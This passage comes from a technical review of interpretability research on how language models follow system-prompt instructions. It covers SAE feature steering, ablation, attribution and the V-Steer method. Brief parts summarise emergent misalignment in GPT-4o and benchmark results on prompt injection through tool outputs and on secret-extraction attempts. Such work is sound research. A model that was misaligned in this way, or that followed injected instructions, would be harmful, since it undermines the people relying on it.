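They measured how far the hybrid's next-word predictions were from the chat model's using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. They ranked 3,176 features by how specific each was to the chat model. Adding the top half reduced the divergence near the start of the reply by 50%, while adding the bottom half reduced it by only 6%. Because both halves contained the same number of features, the difference is good evidence that the chat-specific features affect the output.

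The positions of the template tokens also mattered. Minder and colleagues used the chat model's full activations at template tokens and the base model's everywhere else. The resulting predictions were as close to the chat model's as those from using the top half of the features, or slightly closer. That swap replaced everything at those positions, including whatever the dictionary misses, so it doesn't show that the template features are responsible for the result.

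These results support the suspicion that role probes miss something when they are applied only to the words inside a message, as in the work of Ye and colleagues. But the Gemma 2 template has only user and model turns, so none of these features can be specific to a system tag. The experiment also measured how closely a hybrid's predictions matched the chat model's, and a hybrid could match them closely and still occasionally break an instruction.

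### An assistant feature in GPT-4o

Fine-tuning a model on bad advice about one narrow topic can make it malicious on unrelated topics, an effect known as emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) looks for the SAE features in GPT-4o whose activation fell most after such training. The feature with the largest drop is most active on web pages with explanatory, instructional text. In chats, it peaks at the last token of the marker that opens each assistant message, where it is the most active feature in the dictionary.

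In the system prompt, the feature is active only on the word "ChatGPT", and only slightly. It is also slightly active on "you" in the user's message. Both words refer to the assistant, so the feature seems to respond to mentions of the assistant and has no evident connection with the system role.

The feature does have a causal effect, since adding it at every token brought the misaligned models' rate of misaligned answers below 1%, with incoherent answers also below 1%. Many of the features that were best at repairing the misaligned models had little power to make the original model misaligned when subtracted. OpenAI interprets such features as protective. By the earlier criteria, adding the feature is sufficient, in the loose sense, to repair the misaligned models. The weak effect of subtraction gives little evidence that the original model's good behaviour depends on any one of these features.

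The feature could still be part of how a system prompt sets a character. A prompt that tells the model to play a pirate might lower the feature's activation at the marker where the reply begins, which might in turn change the reply's tone. One test, which OpenAI did not run, would be to switch the persona in the system prompt, measure the activation at that marker, and then restore its usual value to see whether the model stops talking like a pirate.

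### Responding to text and changing the output

Most of the searches so far select features by when they activate. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that this is the wrong criterion for steering and define two scores to separate what activates a feature from how it affects the model's output. Both scores use the feature's top 20 logit-lens words.

The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are among those 20 words. The output score comes from an experiment. Arad and colleagues give the model the neutral opening "In my experience,", amplify the feature strongly, and find which of the 20 words is now ranked highest:

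output score = P(amplified) − P(normal), where P = (1 − r/V) · p

Here p is the word's probability, r is its rank and V is the size of the vocabulary. If amplification makes "hair" the most likely next word with a probability of 0.81, the output score is about 0.81.

One feature in layer 8 is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Steering with it at high strength made the model write "school" over and over, as though the preceding word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it at a suitable strength produced fluent sentences about hair. In samples of 100 features per layer from two Gemma 2 models, high input scores were typical in the first half of the layers, and high output scores were typical in the last third. Features in the layers between scored low on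 both, and few features in any layer scored high on both.

Arad and colleagues report that discarding features with low output scores makes SAE steering two to three times as effective, but the filter accounts for only part of that gain. On AxBench, which scores steering from 0 to 2, the published SAE result for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B was 0.191. Arad and colleagues scored 0.293 at that layer with no filter and 0.546 with the strictest one. At layer 31, the filter raised their score only from 0.387 to 0.470. Filtering therefore improved steering by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07 at both layers.

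The output score also explains part of the *SAIF* result. Features in the last layer tend to promote words, so a search by activation there will mostly find features of that kind, while the same search in earlier layers will find features that detect words. But the score suits instructions with characteristic vocabulary, such as answering in French, better than instructions without it, such as "use fewer than five words". A feature that shortened replies could have an output score of zero. A low score therefore suggests that a feature won't promote its own words, but the feature may still help the model follow a rule.

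### A number that the model read but barely followed

A post by one person, which an online forum's moderators rejected, offers an illustration but only weak evidence. The author fine-tuned a small Gemma model on conversations in which the system prompt gave numerical scores for five personality traits. Some SAE features tracked the neuroticism score with a correlation near 0.9, but they looked like features for numerals and quantities, and steering with them barely changed the model's personality. Steering with a direction built from anxious and calm text did change it, and that direction was made up almost entirely of other features.

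The example is weak evidence that the model reads the setting with one set of features and carries it out with another, because the model hardly followed the setting. In a test with 90 replies, the neuroticism the model expressed had a correlation of −0.015 with the number in the system prompt. The number features may have had no effect because the model had never learned to connect the number with its behaviour, in which case we can infer little from the example about settings that a model does follow. The author also found that the split between the two sets of features was not universal, since the features that detected harmful requests overlapped substantially with those that produced refusals.

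### Clear labels and effective steering

Clearly labelled features might still be a sensible default for steering if they also tended to steer better. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three models, with five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured each SAE's interpretability by how well a language model could predict from a feature's description when the feature would be active, and compared this with the SAE's steering score on AxBench. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.298, which means the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better at steering about 65% of the time.

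They then selected features by how much amplifying each one changed the model's confidence in its most likely next words. This criterion ignores what the feature is about, yet it did better than the output score on all three models:

| Model | All features | Selected by output score | Selected by change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
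| Gemma-2-9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

After selection, the correlation with interpretability was −0.069, which is indistinguishable from zero. This correlation uses each SAE's percentage improvement from selection, and an SAE that already steered well had less room for a large percentage gain. The result therefore doesn't quite support Wang and colleagues' view that interpretability is irrelevant, or even harmful, among the features that steer best. The correlations before and after selection both compare whole SAEs by their averages, so they can't show whether the interpretable features within an SAE are the ones that steer. The evidence on that question comes from individual features, such as Xie's, and is mixed.

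Selecting features by activation alone seems to waste effort. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that it was suboptimal across several steering methods and tasks, and that features pointing in nearly the same direction as a probe steer about equally well. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) chose 300 features that were more often active on safety-related prompts than on neutral text, discarded those with little effect on the output, and measured how strongly they had to amplify each remaining feature to raise the refusal rate by 10 percentage points.

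Features with many close neighbours in the dictionary needed less amplification, with rank correlations as strong as −0.546. Khan and colleagues suggest that this is because steering one feature also steers its neighbours. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, adding 4 units of one also adds about 2 units along the other. An effect that researchers credit to a single feature may therefore come partly from its neighbours.

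On Llama-3.1-8B, all 300 features passed the filter, and each could raise refusals by 10 points. It seems unlikely that the model has 300 separate features specifically for producing refusals. Steering the model strongly in any of many directions may make it refuse more often, and the experiment can't rule this out because it didn't test randomly chosen features for comparison.

Poor steering results are just as ambiguous. A feature that responds to "Answer in Khmer" is normally active on those words in the system prompt, and it affects the answer only if attention carries its contribution there. Adding the same direction at the last token skips that step and puts the feature at a position where later layers may not use it. A fairer test would change the feature on the words of the instruction, in a layer early enough for attention to pass the change on.

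## Removing features and measuring the loss of compliance

Ablation can test whether a feature is necessary for compliance, which steering cannot. The most direct experiment would remove a feature that tracks the system role, or an instruction in the system message, and measure how much less often the model obeys. No published study appears to have done this. The available evidence comes from ablations of related features, and its strength depends on how each experiment removed them.

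### Choosing a replacement value

An activation always has some value along a feature's direction, so removing the feature means replacing that value with another. The formula that Balp-Straffon and colleagues used to set a direction to a chosen value covers the main options:

h′ = h + (T − v · h)v

Here v is the feature's direction and T is the new value. Zero ablation sets T to zero, and mean ablation sets it to the feature's average over many prompts. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, define a feature's causal role by how much this replacement lowers the probability of a reply. Resample ablation takes T from another run, such as the same conversation with "Answer in English" in place of "Answer in Khmer". *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) swapped the outputs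 of whole layers between runs with different personas. The runs differed by only one or a few tokens, so their positions lined up.

Setting an activation to zero can change it more than changing the instruction would. Suppose the activation along a language direction is 6 when the system prompt asks for Khmer and 4 when it asks for English. Replacing the Khmer value with the English value changes the activation by 2, but zeroing it changes it by 6. This may put the model in a state that no prompt would produce. An SAE feature that is active only when the instruction is present avoids this problem, because its value without the instruction is already zero.

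Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. If a is the original value and a′ is the value in the contrasting run, the dose is:

λ = (2T − a − a′) / (a − a′)

A dose of 1 leaves the feature unchanged, 0 removes the contrast between the two runs, and −1 swaps in the opposite value. In the language example, setting the feature to zero (zero ablation) is a dose of −5. Because a and a′ vary across prompts, zero ablation gives each prompt a different dose, so an average loss of compliance can mix mild edits with extreme ones.

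Researchers also have to choose how many features to remove. If either of two features is enough to make the model follow an instruction, the model stops complying only when both are removed. Later layers can also make the effects of two features reinforce or suppress each other. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) therefore tests whether the effects of removing different combinations of features match the sum of the effects of removing each feature separately.

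### Choosing where to edit

Removing a feature at the wrong layer or token could leave compliance unchanged even if the model uses the feature. Suppose attention in layer 10 copies the information in a system-instruction feature from the system prompt's tokens to the last token of the prompt. Editing the system prompt's tokens after layer 12 would be too late, because the information has already been copied, and editing the last token after layer 8 would be too early, because the information has not yet arrived.

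*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) shows this pattern for instructions not to use a particular word. The experiment replaced the whole residual stream at one position with its value from a run without the instruction. In layers 0 to 17, this changed the word's probability by less than 0.01, since later layers could still read the instruction from other positions. When the model had obeyed, the replacement raised the word's probability by 0.24 at layer 26 and by 0.38 at layer 27. The increase at layer 27 was almost inevitable, because it is the final layer and no later layer could restore the instruction's effect.

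An edit at the last prompt token is a reasonable test when the answer is one word. But a model writing a paragraph in Khmer can attend to the system prompt again at every new token, so the same edit might change little beyond the first word.

Later layers can rewrite a direction after an edit at one layer, so *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed a direction linked to derailed answers from all 80 layers of a model. Derailed answers fell from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one run and from 23 to 5 in another. The directions in the two runs came from separate halves of the data and had a cosine similarity of 0.82, so the result doesn't depend on one chance estimate of the direction.

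However, an edit this broad also removes the direction from the user's message and from the answer as the model writes it. If compliance with the system prompt fell, the experiment would not show whether removing the direction from the system prompt's own tokens caused the drop. A narrower edit would be easier to interpret but may miss the feature's effect.

### Why a discovery score doesn't predict the effect of removal

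In an analysis from October 2026, Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show that scores based on how a feature's activation varies with behaviour do not generally determine what removing it will do. They split the average effect of zeroing an SAE feature into two terms:

effect ≈ −Σₜ mean(zₜ) · mean(gₜ) − Σₜ cov(zₜ, gₜ)

Here zₜ is the feature's strength at token t, and gₜ is how much the log-probability of the answer would rise for each unit of the feature added there. The means and covariances are over prompts, and the sums are over tokens. The mean-activation term combines the feature's average strength with its average influence. The covariance term measures whether the feature is strong on the prompts where it has the most influence.

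Suppose a Khmer feature has a strength of 10 on one prompt in ten and zero on the rest. On that one prompt, each unit raises the answer's log-probability by 0.2, and on the others it would have no influence. The mean strength is 1 and the mean influence is 0.02, so the mean-activation term is −0.02. The covariance term is −0.18, so the total is −0.2. This is correct because removing the feature lowers the log-probability by 2 on one prompt in ten, an average of 0.2. A feature for a specific instruction is likely to be similarly rare across a varied set of prompts, so its average activation is a poor measure of its effect.

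A probe that reads only the last token can also miss a feature's whole effect. If the feature is never active at that token, the probe implies that removing the feature changes nothing, but the feature may still matter through earlier tokens. In GPT-2 and two Gemma 2 models, the probe implied practically no change for 29 to 37% of the selected feature-task pairs, although the gradient showed an effect. This problem should be common for system prompts, whose features are often active only near the start of the input.

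Guo and colleagues then removed single features and compared the results with both kinds of prediction. The gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97% of cases, and the probe did so in 17 to 35%. The probe can score below 50% because a prediction of zero counts as wrong. In one case, Gemma-2-9B completed a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Removing the top-ranked feature hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", but removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

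Using the gradient to choose which features to ablate takes only one backward pass per prompt. The gradient only approximates a feature's effect, however, and the approximation failed for most features when Guo and colleagues steered them at five times their maximum activation. Their tasks also covered facts, word puzzles and arithmetic rather than compliance with instructions.

### The best-controlled removal so far

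The nearest well-controlled test is in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (July 2026), which removed features that Gemma-2-2B uses to carry out tasks set by the prompt. The four tasks were copying the word that followed an earlier sequence, giving the label that the prompt had assigned to certain words, completing a rule about invented categories, and translating a word after several examples.

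For each task, the experimenters selected features that were active at the final prompt token on at least 90% of examples. They removed the whole set at that token and measured accuracy on examples that the intact model had answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. As a control, they repeated the removal 20 times with random sets of the same size, matched for how often and how strongly the features were active. They ran the test on three types of SAE, for 12 combinations of task and SAE type. Each cell shows accuracy after removing the selected features, followed by the average for the random sets.

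| Task | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 95.7% / 98.3% | 65.1% / 95.7% | 64.3% / 95.8% |
| Labels | 76.5% / 93.4% | 18.4% / 93.6% | 19.9% / 94.7% |
| Rules | 71.3% / 94.4% | 47.1% / 95.7% | 17.9% / 92.1% |
| Translation | 89.9% / 98.7% | 72.9% / 98.2% | 66.0% / 97.5% |

Accuracy fell in all 12 combinations, always by more than with the random sets. In the label task, removing nine TopK features lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing matched random features lowered it to 93.6%. This is strong evidence that small sets of SAE features can be necessary for normal performance on a task that the prompt defines.

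The size of the loss depends on the dictionary as well as the model. In the same model and layer, removing 25 ReLU features reduced performance on the label task far less than removing nine TopK features. If the study had used only the ReLU dictionary, the model would have seemed to depend much less on these features. A weak result for a system-prompt feature could also be due to the dictionary.

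These features track tasks rather than system-prompt text. The translation features come closest, because the translation prompts open with an instruction such as "Translate English words into German", but the worked examples that follow also show the model what to do. The random controls also can't show that a set of features matters for only one task. Some features appeared in the sets for several tasks, so removing one task's set might also impair performance on the others.

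The same study measured how removing a single feature changes the scores for possible next words. For these task features, the direction of the change usually varied with context. A feature like this can be necessary for a task and still make a poor steering vector, because adding a fixed vector can't reproduce its effect. Failed steering is therefore weak evidence that a feature doesn't help a model apply the rules in a system prompt.

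### Removals closer to instruction following

The most direct attempt to remove features linked to compliance comes from *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026), a study of how AI agents handle conflicting instructions. Leong removed the 20 SAE directions most closely aligned with a compliance direction in Llama-3.3-70B, but the model still mentioned the tool it had been told to use in 100% of replies. The same procedure can change behavior, since applying it to refusal features lowered refusals from 78% to 12%.

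Leong doesn't take the null result as evidence that the direction is irrelevant, and the details support this caution. The best-aligned SAE direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.17 with the compliance direction. About three-quarters of the variance along the compliance direction was in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, which the edit could not change. The measure was also crude, since a reply that named the tool while declining to use it would still count as a mention. The 50 prompts were repeats of only five texts.

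*Weight Patching* (2026) removed individual neurons instead of SAE features, ranking them by how much they contribute to an instruction-dependent signal. Removing the highest-ranked neurons caused a pronounced loss, and restoring them produced a strong recovery. This supports a causal role for these neurons in following instructions generally, but the evidence is not specific to the system message.

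Some studies examine relevant features but don't test whether removing them reduces compliance. The experiment on role coordinates described earlier removed them, but it tested who the models thought had written a message, not whose instructions they would follow. In *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026) extracted directions for six occupational roles by comparing activations under a role's system prompt with activations under the default prompt. Adding these directions without the role prompt raised the share of coherent answers fully in role by up to 22.8 points on Qwen2.5-7B but by at most 7.0 points on Llama-3.1-8B, even though both models' directions had passed the same checks for stability and separability.

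None of the five conditions in that steering experiment removes a role's direction while its system prompt is present. The existing default-prompt activations could supply the replacement value for such a test. If removing the lawyer direction stopped the model from answering like a lawyer when its system prompt assigned that role, while removing another role's direction had little effect, that would be good evidence that the lawyer direction is necessary for following the prompt.

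### When removal has no effect

A model can store the same information along several directions. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, removed a probe's direction from small sequence models and then trained a new probe on the edited activations. The new probe was as accurate as the original in nearly every case. Suppose a model stores "Khmer" in two coordinates and the first probe reads only one. Deleting that coordinate disables the probe, but a new probe can read the other, and so can the model's later layers.

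Jiang therefore kept removing directions and refitting the probe until the probe's accuracy fell to chance or the number of directions removed reached its limit. On two state-tracking tasks, removing one direction had lowered performance by at most 4.9%, which made these representations look almost irrelevant. Removing the larger set eliminated 78 to 98% of above-chance accuracy in nine of ten task-model combinations, compared with at most 3.9% for random sets of the same size.

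Jiang argues that a large drop in compliance from removing one direction doesn't establish necessity, because the information remains in the layer. The information does remain, but the drop is still evidence that the model uses that particular feature if removing comparable directions doesn't cause a similar drop.

A compliance rate can also be too coarse to show a real effect. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) studied how GPT-2 small picks the correct name to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to". The correct name's logit, the score that the model turns into a probability, was normally about 3.7 higher than the wrong name's. Removing a feature tied to the correct name reduced this gap by 0.67 on average, and the model usually still chose correctly. An experiment on system prompts should therefore record how much the model favours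 the compliant answer as well as how often it complies.

Removing fifteen such features together left 98.4% of answers correct, and Munigety concludes that the model has redundant pathways. That may go too far, because each feature responds mainly to one name. Most of the fifteen were probably almost inactive on any given prompt, so removing them would have changed little. Rewording the sentence cut the effect of removal by about half, although the features remained strongly active. A system-prompt feature therefore needs testing on several wordings of the instruction.

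Later components may also make up for a removed signal, an effect called self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues argue that these components often don't switch on in response to the damage. They oppose the signal in the intact model too, and their opposition shrinks when the signal does. In a true-or-false task on four models, the contribution E of most later components followed a straight line within the normal range of activations:

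E(λ) = own + γλ

The constant "own" doesn't depend on the removed signal, and γ is negative for a component that opposes that signal. The researchers examined 81 components, of which 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. That ratio may not be typical, because the researchers chose components whose output weights were clearly connected with truth or falsity.

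Suppose a feature adds 5 units of support for compliance, and a later component responds to it by subtracting 2. Removing the feature lowers support by only 3 units, because the subtraction disappears too. This understates the feature's direct contribution but correctly measures how much compliance depends on the feature. If the later component subtracted all 5 units, removing the feature would have no net effect, even though the model reads it.

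### When removal has a large effect

General damage from removing parts of a model can look like a specific effect. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026), a model answered 65.63% of problems correctly when it reasoned step by step. Removing a selected set of attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, lowered this to zero. Removing random heads lowered it to 37.50%, so 28 of the 66 points could be due to general damage. In a stricter control, removing heads that the same selection procedure chose from random activations lowered accuracy to 12.50%, only 12.5 points above the result for the selected heads.

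The control matters just as much for single directions. A random direction in a space with 4,096 dimensions captures about 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length on average, so removing it barely changes the activation. *H-Probes* (2026) uses graded controls, including a random subspace, the directions along which activations vary most in general, and those along which they vary most at the relevant tokens. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) also removes a direction from a model in which that direction failed validation. If behaviour changed there too, the edit would probably be disrupting the model generally.

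Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, matched each target feature they removed with a control feature of the same size that was active at the same position. In 88 to 100% of pairs, removing the target changed the score of its associated word more than removing the control did. This comparison still favours the target, because the outcome is the score of the word that the target's own direction promotes. For a system-prompt feature, compliance would be a fairer outcome.

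An SAE's reconstruction error can also produce a large effect. Let h = D(z) + e, where D(z) is the reconstruction and e is the part it misses. Suppose researchers remove feature j, put the edited reconstruction into the model, and compare the result with the intact model. The total change to the activation is:

−zⱼdⱼ − e

The first part removes the feature, and the second discards e, everything the dictionary missed. Compliance could fall just because e is missing. In its accuracy tests, the July 2026 study of task features adds e back after the edit, so that only the feature changes. When it measures next-word scores, it leaves e out of both runs, so they differ only in the feature. The second method isolates the feature but tests it in a model that the reconstruction may already have impaired.

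### A test of whether the effect is specific to the system role

To test specificity, researchers can repeat the ablation with the same instruction in the user's message. In this example, one message contains "Answer in Khmer" and the other contains a request for French. The table uses invented numbers to show how often the model answers in Khmer.

| Condition | Khmer instruction in the system message | Khmer instruction in the user message |
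|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 80% | 84% |
| Feature removed | 44% | 72% |
| Matched random feature removed | 74% | 79% |

In the system message, removing the feature lowers compliance by 36 points and removing the random feature lowers it by 6, which leaves an effect of 30 points. In the user message, the losses are 12 and 5 points, which leaves 7. The system-specific effect is the difference between these differences:

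(36 − 6) − (12 − 5) = 23 points

If removing the feature had only damaged the model's ability to write Khmer, compliance should have fallen by similar amounts in both columns, and subtracting one drop from the other would have largely cancelled the damage. The difference would also be zero if compliance fell by 30 points in both columns, as one would expect if the feature were a content signal.

With 100 independent trials in each cell, the 95% confidence interval for the 23 points would run from about 5 to 41. One random feature is also a weak control. Using 20 matched sets, as in the study of task features, would be a better control.

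Comparing drops in percentage points can mislead when the two starting rates are far apart. Suppose the model complies with the system message 60% of the time and with the user message 96% of the time, and removing the feature lowers the log-odds of compliance by 0.81 in both roles. The system rate falls by 20 points, to 40%, but the user rate falls by less than 5, to about 91%. The calculation above would give a system-specific effect of more than 15 points, even though the change in log-odds is the same. Researchers should therefore choose instructions with similar starting rates or compare log-odds.

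Moving an instruction from the system message to the user message usually also moves it later in the conversation, so the 23 points could reflect position instead of role. Another condition could place the Khmer instruction in an earlier user message, about as far from the answer as the system message is. If removing the feature lowered compliance by only 7 points there too, role would be the more likely explanation.

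## Tracing and editing what the answer reads from the system prompt

A system prompt can affect the answer only through attention, so researchers can calculate how much each prompt token contributes to the next word through attention, then strengthen or weaken that contribution. Unlike steering, these edits add no new direction to the model's activations.

### From attention to a next-word score

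Every layer has several attention heads. For each token t, a head calculates a key vector kₜ and a value vector vₜ from the residual stream. At the position where the model is about to choose the next word, the head also calculates a query vector q. Comparing the query with each key gives the attention weights, which add up to 1:

αₜ = exp(q · kₜ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q · kᵢ / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in each vector. The head's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its attention weight:

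o = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …

A matrix W converts this output into the head's addition to the residual stream. After the last layer, the model scores a possible next word y by the dot product of the residual stream with that word's output weights, u(y). The score is therefore a sum of many contributions, including one from each token through each head:

cₜ(y) = αₜ × (u(y) · Wvₜ)

Direct logit attribution adds up these terms over all heads and layers. The total for the system instruction's tokens is the system span's direct contribution, and the user span's is calculated the same way. The model also rescales the residual stream just before the final dot product. Zeng and colleagues omit this step from their derivation. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) fixes the scale at its value in the original run, which keeps the sum linear.

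Suppose the system prompt says "Answer in Khmer", the user asks for French, and the model is about to write "Je". The table uses invented numbers for two attention heads and treats each instruction as a single token. The rest of each head's attention goes to other text.

| Head and instruction | Attention weight | Effect of the value on "Je" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1, system | 0.1 | −2 | −0.2 |
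| Head 1, user | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Head 2, system | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Head 2, user | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |

The system and user instructions each receive a total attention weight of 0.7, but the system instruction adds only 0.1 to the score for "Je", while the user instruction adds 1.7. Attention weights alone would not show this difference. Similarly, *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) reports that measures based on attention weights fail to find heads that transform the text they read instead of copying it.

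### What the sum leaves out

Direct logit attribution measures only what the final position reads directly from a token and passes to the score. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, blocked attention from the answer position to the question. The question's content could still reach the answer because early layers had copied it to the tokens in between.

This matters for system prompts because the user's message comes later, so its tokens can attend to the system prompt. Some of what the sum attributes to the user span may therefore be information that the user's tokens took from the system prompt.

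Self-repair by later layers can also make the loss from removing a component smaller than its direct contribution. McGrath and colleagues compared these two measures for each layer of a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements. The measures disagreed in most layers, and the direct contribution was usually larger. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures self-repair as the gap between them.

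The sum also describes only the first word of the answer. That word usually shows which instruction the model is following when the conflict is over language, but it may not when the conflict is over length, because a ten-sentence reply and a four-sentence reply can easily start with the same word.

### Which text the answer draws on

*Who is In Charge?* applied direct logit attribution to Llama-3.1-8B, scoring whichever token the model ranked highest for its first output token. The favoured side in the table is the system message in system–user conflicts and the majority's view in social-consensus conflicts.

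| Result | System–user | Social consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured side contributes at least as much as the other | 6.5% | 71.0% |
| The two sides push the score in opposite directions | 25.6% | 16.4% |
| Favoured side prevails when they push in opposite directions | 10.9% | 71.7% |

The paper describes all of these figures as percentages of all prompts, but the 10.9% in the last row can't be one, because every case in which the system side prevails over an opposing user side also counts towards the 6.5%. It is most likely a percentage of the opposed cases. If so, the system side prevails over opposition in about 2.8% of all system–user prompts.

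Siqi Zeng concludes that the model detects system–user conflicts more often than social ones but consistently resolves only the social ones in favour of the intended side. "Detects" is too strong, because an instruction to write in Khmer could lower the score of "Je" simply because "Je" is not Khmer, even if the model never compares the two instructions. "Consistently" is also too strong, since the majority's side loses in 28% of the opposed cases.

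The 6.5% figure partly reflects the model's tendency to follow the user. Its top-ranked word usually fits the user's instruction, so the user's text is likely to contribute more to that word. In later tests by Zeng and colleagues, the same model obeyed the system in 7 to 11% of conflicts, a similar rate. The attribution also shows that the user's text favours the chosen word through direct reading, but not why it has more influence. Comparing contributions to two candidate words, one fitting each instruction, would separate the competition between the instructions from general support for the word the model chose.

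Two details of the method also make the columns harder to compare. For social cues, the paper counted the phrase that introduced the constraint, such as a claim that most professionals do this, along with the constraint itself, so the total covered more tokens. The paper also divides each side's contribution by the sum of both. When that sum is negative, the larger contribution gets the smaller share. For instance, contributions of −1 and −3 become shares of 0.25 and 0.75, so the side that lowered the score more appears to have contributed more to it.

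### V-Steer

Attribution becomes a causal test if researchers edit the contributions it identifies. Zeng and colleagues did this with V-Steer, a method that rescales value vectors. While a model writes, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. V-Steer edits the cached values before the answer begins:

1. It runs the model once on the prompt and finds the highest-scoring next token.
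2. For each head, it calculates how much the system span and the user span directly contribute to that token's score.
3. It selects the heads in which the user span contributes more, by at least a small margin.
4. In those heads, it multiplies the system span's values by 3.5 and the user span's values by 0.25.
5. The model then writes its answer from the edited cache.

In the invented example, the method would select only head 1. The system instruction's contribution through that head would change from −0.2 to −0.7, and the user instruction's from 1.5 to 0.375. The combined contribution to "Je" would fall from 1.8 to 0.175, which would make a French opening less likely.

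By default, the spans contain only the words of the two constraints, usually 5 to 20 tokens, and a program finds them by matching text. A simpler version, V-Simple, uses the whole content of the system and user messages. In both versions, the edit comes after the prompt's tokens have influenced one another, so it changes only what the answer reads from them.

Zeng and colleagues tested V-Steer on Geng and colleagues' conflicts. The table shows how often each model obeyed the system constraint when the instructions were short.

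| Model | No steering | "You must always follow this constraint" added | V-Steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.8% | 10.8% | 83.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.1% | 11.8% | 74.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14.2% | 31.7% | 83.2% |

V-Steer reached 70 to 92% with longer instructions or with the task repeated in both messages. These large effects are better evidence about the system text than similar gains from an added direction would be, because multiplying the values for "Answer in Khmer" can only amplify information the model has already computed at those tokens. An added direction could supply the information itself.

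However, V-Steer also weakens the competing instruction. On Llama-3.1-8B, V-Simple raised compliance from 6.8% to 42.5% by boosting the system message alone. Compliance reached 60.6% when it also cut the user message's values by a quarter, and 82.9% when it cut them by three-quarters. Zeng and colleagues conclude from another benchmark that boosting matters more than suppression, but here boosting added about 36 points and suppression added up to 40 more.

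With the user's text fully suppressed, the models obeyed the system prompt about as often as the models in Geng and colleagues' study obeyed a constraint that nothing else conflicted with. Much of V-Steer's effect may therefore resemble deleting the user's constraint from the prompt. Boosting the system text without suppressing the user's text gives clearer evidence that the system text can compete with it.

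### Choosing the heads

To check whether the choice of heads matters, Zeng and colleagues edited different sets of heads in Llama-3.1-8B:

| Heads edited | System compliance |
|---|---|
| Selected by direct logit attribution | 83.5% |
| Selected by a gradient method | 83.8% |
| All heads | 83.9% |
| A random half | 58.6% |
| Only the heads that attribution did not select | 5.4% |

The gradient method also estimates a head's effects through later layers, which direct attribution ignores. Zeng and colleagues infer from the two methods' similar scores that they find essentially the same heads, but editing every head works just as well, so similar scores don't show this. The main benefit of selecting heads was that fewer replies contained repetitive text (0.02%, compared with 0.29% when all heads were edited).

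The failure of the unselected heads is also hard to interpret without knowing how many there were. In Llama-3.1-8B, four heads share each set of values, and V-Steer edits the shared values if any of the four qualifies. If each head had an independent 50% chance of qualifying, V-Steer would edit 94% of the sets and leave 6% for the comparison. Testing a random group of the same size would show whether the unselected heads matter less than others or there are just too few of them to have an effect.

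### Costs and harder conflicts

Boosting the system message and weakening the user's can hurt performance on tasks where the two don't conflict. With the default strengths, V-Simple lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 66.1% to 57.6%. This is unsurprising because the questions are in the user message, which the method weakens. Cutting the user message's values by only a quarter reduced the loss to 1.9 points. V-Steer runs at almost the same speed as the unedited model because it edits the cache only once.

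Zeng and colleagues also used IHEval, a benchmark of conflicts between system messages, user messages, conversation history and tool outputs. V-Steer raised Llama-3.1-8B's average from 11.4% to 38.3%, but the results varied widely:

| Conflict | No steering | V-Steer |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting and similar rules, one turn | 14.5% | 77.1% |
| The same rules, several turns | 20.1% | 64.5% |
| User tries to trigger a forbidden response | 19.2% | 58.7% |
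| User tries to extract a secret | 11.3% | 19.4% |
| Instruction injected into a tool's output | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The zero for tool outputs is weak evidence about the system prompt's authority. The model also scored zero on that task when the instructions agreed with one another, so something other than the conflict was preventing success. The results for defence against forbidden responses, by contrast, may overstate the effect of steering. Zeng and colleagues found that at very high steering strengths, attacks could fail because the model's text had broken down, and the benchmark counts those failures as successful defences.

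### Boosting attention

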